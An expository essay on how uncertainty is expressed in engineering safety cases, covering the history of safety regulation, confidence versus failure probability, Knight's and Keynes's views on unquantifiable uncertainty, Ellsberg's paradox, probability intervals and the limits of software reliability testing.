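# Qualitative and quantitative assessment of uncertainty in safety cases

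## What a safety case is and what a probability in it can mean

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The people who build or run the system usually write it, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. Nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railway signalling and some medical devices have safety cases, and researchers now propose them for the most capable AI models. Many engineers prefer the wider term "assurance case", which covers arguments of the same form about security and other properties as well as safety.

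No safety case proves its conclusion, because tests cover only a fraction of what can happen and the list of hazards may be incomplete. Decision-makers therefore want to know how uncertain the conclusion is, and often ask for a number. That number may be the rate at which a machine fails or the strength of someone's belief in an argument about the machine, and people easily confuse the two.

### From prescribed rules to an argued case

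Older safety laws prescribed remedies for specific dangers. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery, a British coal mine, and blocked the only shaft. The accident killed 204 miners, and new legislation then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the history of safety regulation from rules like this one to the present. Such rules work well against kinds of accident that have already happened, but do little about the new ways a new kind of machine can fail.

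Britain turned away from prescribed safety measures in 1972, with the report of a government committee under Lord Robens. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) summarises the committee's two complaints about such measures. They encouraged firms to comply without thinking and so miss chances to reduce risk, and lawmaking took so long that a rule was often out of date before or soon after it took effect. The committee wanted those who create a risk to be responsible for controlling it. Regulations should set goals and leave the means open, and controls should be "reasonably practicable", which allows cost to be considered.

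The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 followed this approach. That same year, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted rules that would have required hazardous installations to produce what was essentially a safety case. Offshore oil kept its older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases there too, and Rushby writes that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. We cannot tell from that figure how much of the fall was due to safety cases, because other things also changed after the disaster.

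The British nuclear industry had started earlier, after the Windscale accident of 1957. Its first safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, engineers considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they added an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. The argument was still in prose and hard to find. Rushby cites three reviewers who wrote in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument. From the 1990s onward, engineers increasingly drew these arguments as trees of claims.

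SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, lists standards and guidance for safety cases in medicine, nuclear power, cars, rail, air traffic, oil and gas, and defence. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for a safety case from makers of infusion pumps, which feed fluids into a patient at a controlled rate.

### A small example

Suppose a chemical reactor has an automatic shutdown system. Every occasion on which the system has to act is a "demand", and engineers call the chance that it then fails the probability of failure on demand. A very small safety case for it, far smaller than any real one, could look like this:

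- Top claim: in this plant, the shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.
- Subclaim A: it fails less than once in 10,000 demands that begin with a loss of cooling.
- Subclaim B: it fails less than once in 10,000 demands that begin with a blocked outlet.
- Side-claim: every demand begins with one of these two events, and none begins with both.
- Evidence: test records for simulated cooling failures, test records for simulated blockages, and the report of a hazard analysis.

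If the subclaims and the side-claim are all true, the top claim must be true, because the average of two rates below 1 in 10,000 is also below 1 in 10,000, whatever the mix of cooling failures and blockages.

The side-claim is easy to overlook. Suppose a worker can feed in the wrong catalyst and start a runaway reaction that no test included. Subclaims A and B would still be true, but the top claim might be false. The computer scientist John Rushby gives a similar example from aviation. An argument that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them must also assume that there are no other modes. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, also a computer scientist, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that checks an argument's logic, and the specific objections to it, before anyone calculates a probability. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*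 (2024), they point out that a side-claim is, in strict logic, one more premise, but they treat it separately because it is so often where the doubt is. To support a claim that the list of hazards is complete, they suggest evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence describes the search but cannot show directly that the team missed nothing.

There is also a gap between the evidence and the subclaims. The test record supports the claim that the system shut the reactor down in every simulated cooling failure, but Subclaim A concerns real cooling failures in the coming years. Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to state these as two separate claims, "something measured" and "something useful", and to justify the step between them.

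### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world. Even someone who knew the exact failure rate of the shutdown system would not know whether a valve will stick the next time the cooling fails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the simulated cooling failures either resemble real ones or don't, but the assessors don't know which. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the number of sensors that fail during a mission as an example of aleatory uncertainty, and whether the evidence for some attribute is really conclusive as an example of epistemic uncertainty. They write that both kinds can be reduced at a cost, but neither can be eliminated. Adding a second valve makes failure rarer, while adding a second team of hazard analysts makes the assessors better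 informed but doesn't change the reactor unless the team finds something to repair.

Probability has two common readings that roughly match. A failure probability of "1 in 10,000" can be read as a frequency, meaning the proportion of failures in a very long run of demands. A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that states how strongly a person believes something. Bloomfield and Rushby use the subjective reading to define confidence in a claim as the assessor's estimate of the probability that the claim is true, and doubt as 1 minus confidence. These estimates must obey the rules of probability, so nobody may be 95% confident in a claim and 10% confident in its opposite. They are still judgements, although assessors can combine them with measurements such as a run of tests without failure.

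The meaning of "confidence" has varied somewhat. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) defines it as the degree of belief that the case justifies the top claim so well that no credible doubt could change the decision. This is different from belief in the claim itself. An assessor who has seen the same shutdown system work in twenty other plants may be nearly sure of the top claim and still reject the argument for it as badly made. A report that gives a figure for confidence therefore needs to state whether the assessor was judging the claim or its justification.

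### Three places where a probability can stand

In the reactor example, the claim itself includes a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby call this internal assessment and recommend it wherever the decision requires an explicit figure, as for some nuclear systems. The evidence and lower claims then also include probabilities, and each step of the argument uses an accepted theory, such as reliability estimation, to derive the higher claim's probability from those below it.

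In an external assessment, the assessors attach a probability to their belief in a claim that itself contains no number, such as "the system is correct". Bloomfield and Rushby think these probabilities are mainly useful for comparing arguments and for deciding how much assurance work to do on a less critical system. Methods exist for calculating the probabilities from the parts of an argument, but they are disputed.

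*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds an indirect form, in which a developer shows compliance with a standard and the standard supplies the probability. The maker of the shutdown system might show only that it followed every procedure required for equipment of a certain integrity level (a grade of rigour that some standards tie to a failure rate). The probability is then justified only if following the procedures really produces that failure rate, and standards seldom explain why it would. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, describes 71 objectives for the most critical software but, as Rushby observes, contains no explicit rationale for its methods. Its support comes from experience. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, though they had traced some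 to faulty requirements. A new kind of system has no such record, and Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI had no comparable standard either.

### Two numbers in one sentence

An assessor of the reactor might report that she is 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 10,000 is a limit on the shutdown system's failure frequency, and the system meets it or not regardless of whether anyone has written a safety case. The 95% is how confident the assessor is, given the argument in front of her, that the system meets that limit. If a colleague points out the wrong catalyst, her confidence may drop to 60% even though the plant has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it plausible to treat aleatory uncertainty (here, the failure frequency) inside the argument and to assess epistemic uncertainty (here, the assessor's confidence) from outside it.

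The sentence does not mean that the system works 95% of the time. Nor does it put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, because the remaining 5% has to go somewhere. Bloomfield (2024), in a set of slides on nuclear software, gives a formula that keeps the two numbers apart:

expected failure probability = target × confidence + (1 − confidence) × worst case

The worst case is the highest failure probability that the system could have if the judgement about the target is wrong. With a target of 1 in 10,000, confidence of 95% and a worst case of 1 in 100, the result is 0.000095 + 0.0005, or about 1 in 1,700. More than four-fifths of it comes from the 5% doubt. If the assessors cannot rule out that the shutdown system fails every time, the worst case is 1 and the result is about 1 in 20. The original sentence therefore needed to include the worst case as well as the target and the confidence.

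Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. According to the records, 1 in 20 of her past forecasts of sun was wrong. If her past performance is a guide to the future, she can say that she expects sun and is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% is a property of the forecasting process and the reasoning behind it. This would be true even if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 10% chance of rain.

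The analogy makes the distinction clear, but it makes the probabilities in safety cases look better supported than they usually are. The forecaster has made many similar forecasts and learned the next day whether each was right, so she can get her 95% by counting. Hardly anyone has a long record of similar safety cases whose conclusions have been checked, and checking a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may take decades. The assessor's 95% usually has to come from judgement about a single argument, which is much weaker evidence than the forecaster's record.

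### How the wording of a claim divides the uncertainty

The same evidence justifies more confidence in a modest claim than in a bold one. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer can either claim that the deployed system poses no cyber risk at all and accept lower confidence in the argument, or claim only that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than some percentage, for which confidence may be higher. For the reactor, an assessor who is 95% confident in "less than once in 10,000 demands" must be at least as confident in "less than once in 100", since the stricter claim implies the looser one. A high confidence figure is therefore of little use to a reader who has not checked which claim it applies to.

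The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes absolute claims from probabilistic ones, but published examples range more finely, from unconditional claims to claims that include a level of confidence. "The system is correct" is unconditional, and all the uncertainty lies in the assessor's confidence in it. She may be 95% confident, meaning that she sees a 5% chance that the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues examine the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It also contains no number, but "unacceptable" implies a limit that somebody has to set, and two readers may both accept the claim with different limits in mind. A claim that the probability of failure on demand is below one in a million includes the limit and omits only the assessor's confidence.

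The last of the four forms puts the confidence inside the claim as well, as in the manifesto's example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", that is, better than 99.9%. For many purposes this is the most complete form, but a reader can still ask how sure the assessors are that the evidence deserves 95%, because the calculation behind that figure has its own model and assumptions. For example, if the tests left out the wrong catalyst, the 95% does not account for it either.

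The claim therefore always leaves out some uncertainty, however carefully its author words it. The questions to settle are which of these numbers anyone can justify, and what must accompany a number so that the decision-maker knows what it leaves out.

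## Why some uncertainties are said to resist quantification

Much of the case against putting numbers on safety judgements goes back to a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) while trying to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that a known probability of loss cannot explain profit, because a firm can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. For example, a nearly constant share of a champagne maker's bottles burst, so the maker adds the loss to the price. Knight reserved "risk" for measurable cases like this one and used "uncertainty" where nobody can measure the probability, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

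Knight's distinction depends on whether the assessor has cases to count, so it differs from the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. An assessor may not know whether a particular valve came from a faulty batch. Her uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, but she can put a number on it if the maker's records show that 1 in 50 valves came from that batch.

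### No class of similar cases

Knight describes three ways of arriving at a probability. For a perfect die, anyone can calculate it from the number of faces. For a house fire, insurers have to count the fires among many similar houses. He calls the third way an estimate, and his example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. Too few similar decisions exist to tabulate, but the manufacturer still forms an opinion about the outcome, and then another about how likely the first is to be right. Knight accepts that people express this second opinion as a fraction, but he thinks it "fatally misleading" to treat the fraction as an objective probability. An assessor who is 95% confident in a single safety argument is in the same position as the manufacturer.

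To estimate a new design's probability of failure objectively, an assessor would need a count of failures among similar systems in similar conditions. An assessor can always find some class of systems by widening it, for example to all shutdown systems or all chemical plants, but each class gives a different frequency, and a poorly chosen class gives a misleading one. Knight repeats a statistician's example, in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This was not evidence that the Philippines were healthier, because the general population includes the old and the sick.

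Narrowing the class has its own difficulty, which the economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated, also in 1921, with a lawsuit. A woman who had reached the last 50 in a beauty contest with 12 prizes sued over losing her chance to compete for one, and the jury awarded her £100. A judge put the average chance at about one in four, but she had improved her chance by coming top in her district, and the result depended on the taste of the man who made the final choice. Nobody could say how much either fact mattered. Keynes thought the court could reach a usable figure only by ignoring part of the evidence.

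An assessor who applies the average failure rate of older shutdown systems to a new one ignores the differences between them. This can be reasonable if she tells the reader what she ignored. Knight conceded that statistics and estimates differ only in degree, since no two houses are exactly alike and hardly any judgement lacks some basis for comparison. It is therefore useful to ask how closely the available cases resemble the new one. Testing the system itself supplies closer cases, but engineers dispute whether software has a failure probability at all, since it responds to the same input in the same way every time.

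### How much evidence a number rests on

Keynes also pointed out that a probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another contains them in an unknown mixture. With nothing to favour either colour, the probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but we know much more about the first. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument. New relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

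A failure probability in a safety case does not show how much evidence supports it. Two assessors may both report a probability of 1 in 1,000, one after years of operation and the other after an afternoon's discussion. A single bad test result should hardly change the first assessor's estimate but might change the second's a great deal.

Weight is itself hard to measure. Adding a relevant test to a body of evidence increases its weight, but often there is no way to compare the weights of two different bodies of evidence. Keynes imagines three sets of experiments, each meant to support a different generalisation. One set has the most experiments, another varies the conditions most carefully, and the last aims at the widest conclusion. He saw no answer to the question of which generalisation was most probable. An assessor who has to choose between a thousand more tests and a second hazard analysis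 faces a similar problem. Keynes was also unsure how important weight is in practice. It is often sensible to collect more information before acting, but he found no clear principle for when to stop.

### Hazards nobody has listed

In these examples the possible outcomes are at least known: the ball is black or white, and the house burns or doesn't. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy, argues that experts who advise governments too often treat every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk. He separates doubt about probabilities from doubt about outcomes, which gives four conditions. The examples here apply these conditions to the chemical reactor.

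| Condition | Are the outcomes clear? | Is there a firm basis for probabilities? | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | A common type of valve sticks |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | A new control program fails to close the valve |
| Ambiguity | No, people disagree about what counts as harm | Yes | Neighbours count a foul-smelling gas release as an accident and the owner does not |
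| Ignorance | No | No | The reactor fails through a chemical reaction that nobody knows about |

*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) adds that ambiguity can continue after the event, because people may agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was harmful. It also warns that these categories are not objective grades of knowledge. Two experts may disagree about whether the same evidence about the control program justifies a probability.

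Ignorance is the hardest condition to address in a safety case because an assessor cannot put a number on a hazard she has not described. She might estimate the chance that her list of hazards is incomplete by counting how often engineers discovered a serious new hazard in earlier plants of the same kind. If that happened in 3 of 40 plants over ten years, her starting estimate would be 7.5%. But this method requires a class of similar plants, and it does not measure how severe the next new hazard would be. Some methods, such as Dempster-Shafer theory, allow her to leave part of her belief unassigned, but they cannot identify the missing hazards.

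If an analyst makes no allowance for unlisted hazards, her calculation gives them a probability of zero. Stirling's examples show why this is dangerous. Halogenated hydrocarbons seemed inert and harmless until scientists found that they were damaging the ozone layer. Regulators were also slow to recognise new ways in which spongiform encephalopathies, a group of fatal brain diseases, could spread through animal feed and the food chain. Stirling writes that in such cases people noticed the early warnings outside formal risk assessment. We cannot use these examples to estimate how often such warnings prove right, because he chose cases that turned out badly. We would also need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing.

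### Doubt about the model

A calculation can also fail when every possible outcome has been listed. In Understanding Uncertainty's *Uncertainty in Science*, a speaker at a Royal Society meeting discusses a supposed one-in-a-trillion chance of getting a box of double-yolked eggs. Multiplying the chance that one egg has two yolks by itself for every egg in the box gives a figure this small, but it assumes that the eggs are independent. Packers can detect double-yolked eggs and box them together, and the speaker bought such a box in a supermarket.

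Safety calculations that multiply the failure probabilities of two backup systems assume that the systems fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the calculation gives one joint failure in a million. But if a flood in a shared cable tunnel could disable both, the correct figure may be closer to the probability of the flood. To include this possible error in the result, an assessor would need the probability that the model is wrong and the probability of failure if it is. A long record of the model's successes and errors could supply both probabilities, but models of rare accidents seldom have one. Averaging several models does not solve the problem, because the average covers only the models that someone has thought of.

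Comparing studies of the same subject shows the size of the problem. Stirling collected 63 studies of what different energy technologies cost society through damage to health and the environment. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and their overlapping ranges could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. He considers this field one of the most mature in quantitative risk comparison.

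The studies are good evidence against trusting the range in any single report, but weaker evidence that numbers are useless. Some of the spread may come from different decisions about which harms to include, which is ambiguity rather than ignorance of a common quantity. The published figures also let readers see how far apart the teams were, which would have been hidden if all 63 had written "moderate impact". Stirling thinks risk calculation can be appropriate for consumer products in normal use, general road and airline safety statistics, and familiar diseases, though surprises are possible there too.

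### Opponents who adapt

The chance of a successful attack can be harder to estimate than the chance of an equipment failure, because a burglar or hacker may read the safety case and adapt to it. An estimate based on past attacks assumes that future attackers will behave like past ones, but every improvement in the defences gives them a reason to change by making some other route more attractive.

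Suppose a plant has two gates and one guard, and an intruder succeeds if he chooses the unguarded gate. In the past, 90% of attempts were at the front gate, so the manager keeps the guard there and expects only 10% of intruders to get in. But an intruder who watches the plant for a week will use the back gate and succeed every time. The 10% figure was accurate for earlier intruders but became wrong because the manager relied on it.

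The manager can do better by having the guard toss a coin every night to choose which gate to guard. An intruder who cannot see the result then succeeds half the time, whichever gate he chooses. The manager can therefore estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds without a probability for the intruder's choice. This estimate assumes there are only two ways in, however, and does not include the chance that anyone will try. That chance depends on what the intruder wants and which other targets are available, and a change in either can make past frequencies useless.

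### The behaviour of organisations

A safety case usually assumes that people will inspect the equipment, repair it and obey the operating limits. Probabilistic risk assessments, which calculate accident probabilities from models of how component failures and human errors combine, include estimates of how often people make routine slips, such as misreading a gauge. Operators can repeat tasks such as reading a gauge many times in a simulator while someone counts the errors.

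Simulators do not show how often a plant's managers will postpone maintenance to meet a production target. Such decisions are rarer than slips and depend on budgets, owners and personalities that may change during the plant's life. One decision can also weaken several protections at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail. The people who know most about these decisions may have reasons not to report them.

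Knight's book suggests a partial remedy. When a decision has no close parallel, we can group it with other decisions by the same person. Knight thought businesses constantly judge people this way. A regulator can likewise examine how an operator responded to earlier incidents. That record gives some reason to trust one operator more than another, but a merger or financial crisis can quickly make it unreliable.

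The experts who assess risks work under pressure too. Stirling served on a 2003 British review of genetically modified crops that openly reported gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion. He writes that the minutes documented covert attempts to damage his career. One participant's account cannot show how common such pressure is, but it suggests that published estimates may vary less than experts' honest opinions.

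### The argument from coherent choice

A strong objection to these arguments is that people can have subjective probabilities even when a record is missing, because we can infer those probabilities from what they are willing to choose. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held this view in works published in 1931, as did Leonard Savage in a 1954 book.

An assessor's probability can be inferred from the prices at which she would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the shutdown system fails this year. If $10 is the most she would pay for the ticket and the least she would sell it for, her probability of failure is 10%. Now suppose she would also pay $95 for a ticket that pays $100 if the system does not fail. Someone who sells her both tickets receives $105 and pays back $100 whether or not the system fails, so she is certain to lose $5. De Finetti showed that a person can be exposed to a certain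 loss in this way if, and only if, her prices break the rules of probability.

Savage started from preferences between actions rather than from prices. He listed seven postulates that he thought a reasonable person would want to follow. One of them, part of what he called the sure-thing principle, requires people choosing between two actions to ignore any circumstance in which both have the same result. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all seven, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. The person then chooses as if she multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability and picked the action with the highest total.

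On this view, the five sources of uncertainty make probabilities harder to agree on, but not impossible to assign. Both critics partly agree. Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, and denies only that these yield a single objective value. Knight wrote that whether an uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how someone acts when facing one isolated decision.

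### What a decision to deploy implies

Consider a company that will gain 10 million dollars by deploying a system, but will lose 10 billion if the system causes an accident. Call the probability of an accident p. On average, deployment gains the company

10 million − p × 10 billion

This is positive only if p is below 1 in 1,000. A company that deploys the system is therefore acting as if p were below that threshold, even if the executive who approves deployment says that the risk "cannot be quantified". A company that holds back is acting as if p were at or above it.

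However, the 1 in 1,000 comes entirely from the two sums of money. If the gain rises to 100 million, the limit rises to 1 in 100, although the system is no more dangerous. Deploying implies the same limit whether the company ran thousands of tests or none. The decision also fits any lower probability, such as 1 in a billion. The choice limits what the company can believe if it is choosing consistently, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

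The bound also depends on who pays for the damage. If the law limits the company's share to 1 billion, the company can deploy at any probability below 1 in 100 and still expect to gain. For society, the bound is still 1 in 1,000 if only the company gains. The calculation also treats a loss of 10 billion as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of 10 million, but a company that the larger loss would destroy may consider it worse than that.

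Savage's theorem concerns only consistency, so it does not fill this gap. One assessor may put the probability at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in a million, and both can satisfy every postulate. A safety case needs reasons for preferring one of these numbers, and those reasons have to come from the kinds of evidence that Knight and Stirling found missing. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the assessors do not need an exact probability, only enough evidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. If they can defend an upper bound of 1 in 5,000, they do not need a more precise estimate.

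### Ellsberg's urn

The argument from coherent choice also assumes that reasonable people want their choices to fit a single set of probabilities. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg devised an example in which many do not. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the player chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

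| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B, because they know that 30 balls win with A, while B might have no winning balls. They also prefer D to C, because they know that 60 balls win with D, while C might have as few as 30. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Choosing A over B implies that red is more probable than black, but choosing D over C implies that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more probable than red.

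The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D. If we ignore yellow, as Savage requires, choosing between C and D is the same as choosing between A and B. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that no meaningful probabilities can be inferred from such choices, even approximately. In his account, people make them deliberately rather than out of confusion, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. He called such situations "ambiguous", meaning that the information about probabilities is poor, whereas Stirling uses the word for disagreement about outcomes.

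Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, answered by adding a coin toss. Suppose the player tosses a coin before the draw and takes bet A on heads and bet D on tails. She then has a 50% chance of $100 whatever colour is drawn. The same is true if she takes B on heads and C on tails. The two plans are equally good, yet she strictly prefers A to B and D to C, so her preferences conflict if she looks at the whole plan. The argument is less damaging when no coin is available and she has to place a single bet, as is usually the case for a regulator who licenses a plant.

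The urn example shows that two people can agree on every fact and still choose differently because one of them dislikes unknown probabilities more, though this does not make the dislike wise. We therefore cannot infer an assessor's estimate of the probability of failure from her safety decision alone. If she rejects a poorly understood system, she may think failure is probable, or she may be unwilling to rely on her estimate.

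### Probability intervals

If a single probability would be too precise, an assessor can give a range. The statistician Peter Walley developed the most thorough version of this idea in a 1991 book. He dropped the assumption that a person must have one price at which she will both buy and sell a bet. She might pay up to $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if the system fails, sell one only for $15 or more, and decline to trade at prices in between. Her lower probability of failure is then 2% and her upper probability 15%. Walley's rules still prevent her from accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

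In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is exactly one third, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to two thirds. Intervals thus distinguish good information from poor information, whereas single probabilities would be one third for both colours. Intervals can also represent almost complete ignorance. In one of Walley's models, with a cautious setting, the probability of failure on the next demand ranges from 0 to 1 before any tests, and from 0 to 2/(n + 2) after n tests without a failure. The upper end is 1 in 50 after 98 successful tests and 1 in 1,000 after 1,998. With a less cautious setting, 999 tests are enough for 1 in 1,000. The evidence doesn't determine which setting to use, and the interval, like a single number, leaves out any hazard that the tests left out.

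A wider interval does not always mean less evidence. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, so the probability of heads is one half. Suppose also that we know nothing about some unrelated claim, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1. A reliable witness then tells us that the coin shows heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The probability of heads must now equal that of the claim, so it also ranges from 0 to 1. We have gained relevant evidence, which increases what Keynes called weight, yet our interval is now as wide as it can be. The width of an interval is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the assessors know.

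An interval is most useful to a decision-maker when it lies entirely on one side of the limit. If the assessors of the 10-billion-dollar system can defend a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, the company can expect to gain at either end. If they can defend only a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, deployment gains 9.9 million dollars on average at the favourable end and loses 90 million on average at the other. The company then cannot decide from the interval alone and must either collect more evidence or adopt a further rule.

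One such rule is to assume the worst end, which means not deploying. In 1956 Ellsberg criticised a similar rule in the theory of games as suitable only for a "reluctant duelist", someone forced to fight who wants to lose as little as possible. That may describe a safety regulator fairly well, but if the upper end is always high for new technology, the rule forbids nearly everything new. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. In this example the company would deploy only if it gave the best case more than about 90% of the weight. The company cannot work out the right weight from the test records, and where the public would bear most of the loss, there is a good argument that the company should not choose it alone.

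## What testing and operating experience can show about rare failures

A program's errors in service occur by chance because its inputs come from surroundings that vary by chance. The program itself gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same internal state, so a wrong output recurs on every repetition, whereas a worn valve sticks only on some occasions. Some engineers therefore conclude that software is simply correct or incorrect and has no failure probability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) accept this for a program considered alone, but not for one in service, where the uncertainty lies in which inputs will occur.

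Suppose the program in the reactor's shutdown system closes the valve too late whenever the pressure jumps while a temperature sensor is restarting. The fault is always there, but it causes a failure only on the 1 in 50,000 demands when this happens, so the probability of failure on demand is 1 in 50,000. Engineers would repair the fault if they knew about it, but even if they don't, they can estimate how often the program fails by testing it on demands like those it will receive in service.

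Standards have not settled whether software reliability can be quantified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing of software but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The guidelines for airliner software have long set no numerical requirement for software errors, because their writers did not trust the available methods. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

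### The bound from tests without a failure

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, and suppose each test is an independent demand of the kind that occurs in service. The chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, which engineers could finish in three weeks if they simulated one demand a minute. If one of the tests fails, they need about 47,000 in total to support the same limit, provided they don't change the program. If they repair it, it becomes a new program and, strictly, they have to start counting again.

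The same formula applies to failures per hour. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one per billion hours, and demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel reduces this to 342 years.

The 95% in this calculation means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not an assessor's degree of belief. Suppose that one of 100 shutdown systems never fails and the other 99 each have a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000. After 30,000 tests each, the good one and, on average, five of the bad ones will have passed. A system that passed therefore has only about a 17% chance of being the good one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two meanings of "confidence" are radically different, although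 people base decisions on either.

### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure of a flight-control computer that just met a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that their makers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

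The expected test time depends on how often the system receives an input. A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, so testers can hardly test it faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time under the same requirement drops to about 1.3 years. The same applies to a shutdown system that acts a few times a year, if simulated demands run quickly and someone can tell whether each response was right.

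Even if a program improves steadily as developers repair the faults that tests reveal, reaching a very low failure probability this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs, but the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

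Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as faults are removed, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also asked how long a system that has run without failure can be expected to go on. Suppose it has run for T hours, and the observer began with no reason to think one failure rate more plausible than another. Then:

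chance of running another t hours without failure = T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 90% chance of lasting another 111 hours, but only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is rather unrealistic, since an observer usually knows something about how a system was built. They therefore worked backwards, asking what she would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, she must already give it a 46% chance before the test begins, so nearly all her confidence has to come from sources other than the test.

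The other sources of evidence are less helpful than they seem. If a development method has produced n successes in n projects, and the observer started out ignorant about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system misses its target. A mathematical proof of correctness may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

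Developers can also install two programs written by separate teams, so that one can work when the other fails. Multiplying their failure probabilities is unsafe here too, because some demands are hard for every team. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if the teams never communicated, both programs fail together once in 10,000 demands, rather than the once in a million that multiplying would give. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with several versions found improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply.

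Extremely reliable software may still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a particular system will be that reliable. One way around this is to design the plant so that its safety does not depend on the software being so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000, so any further protection had to come from separate equipment.

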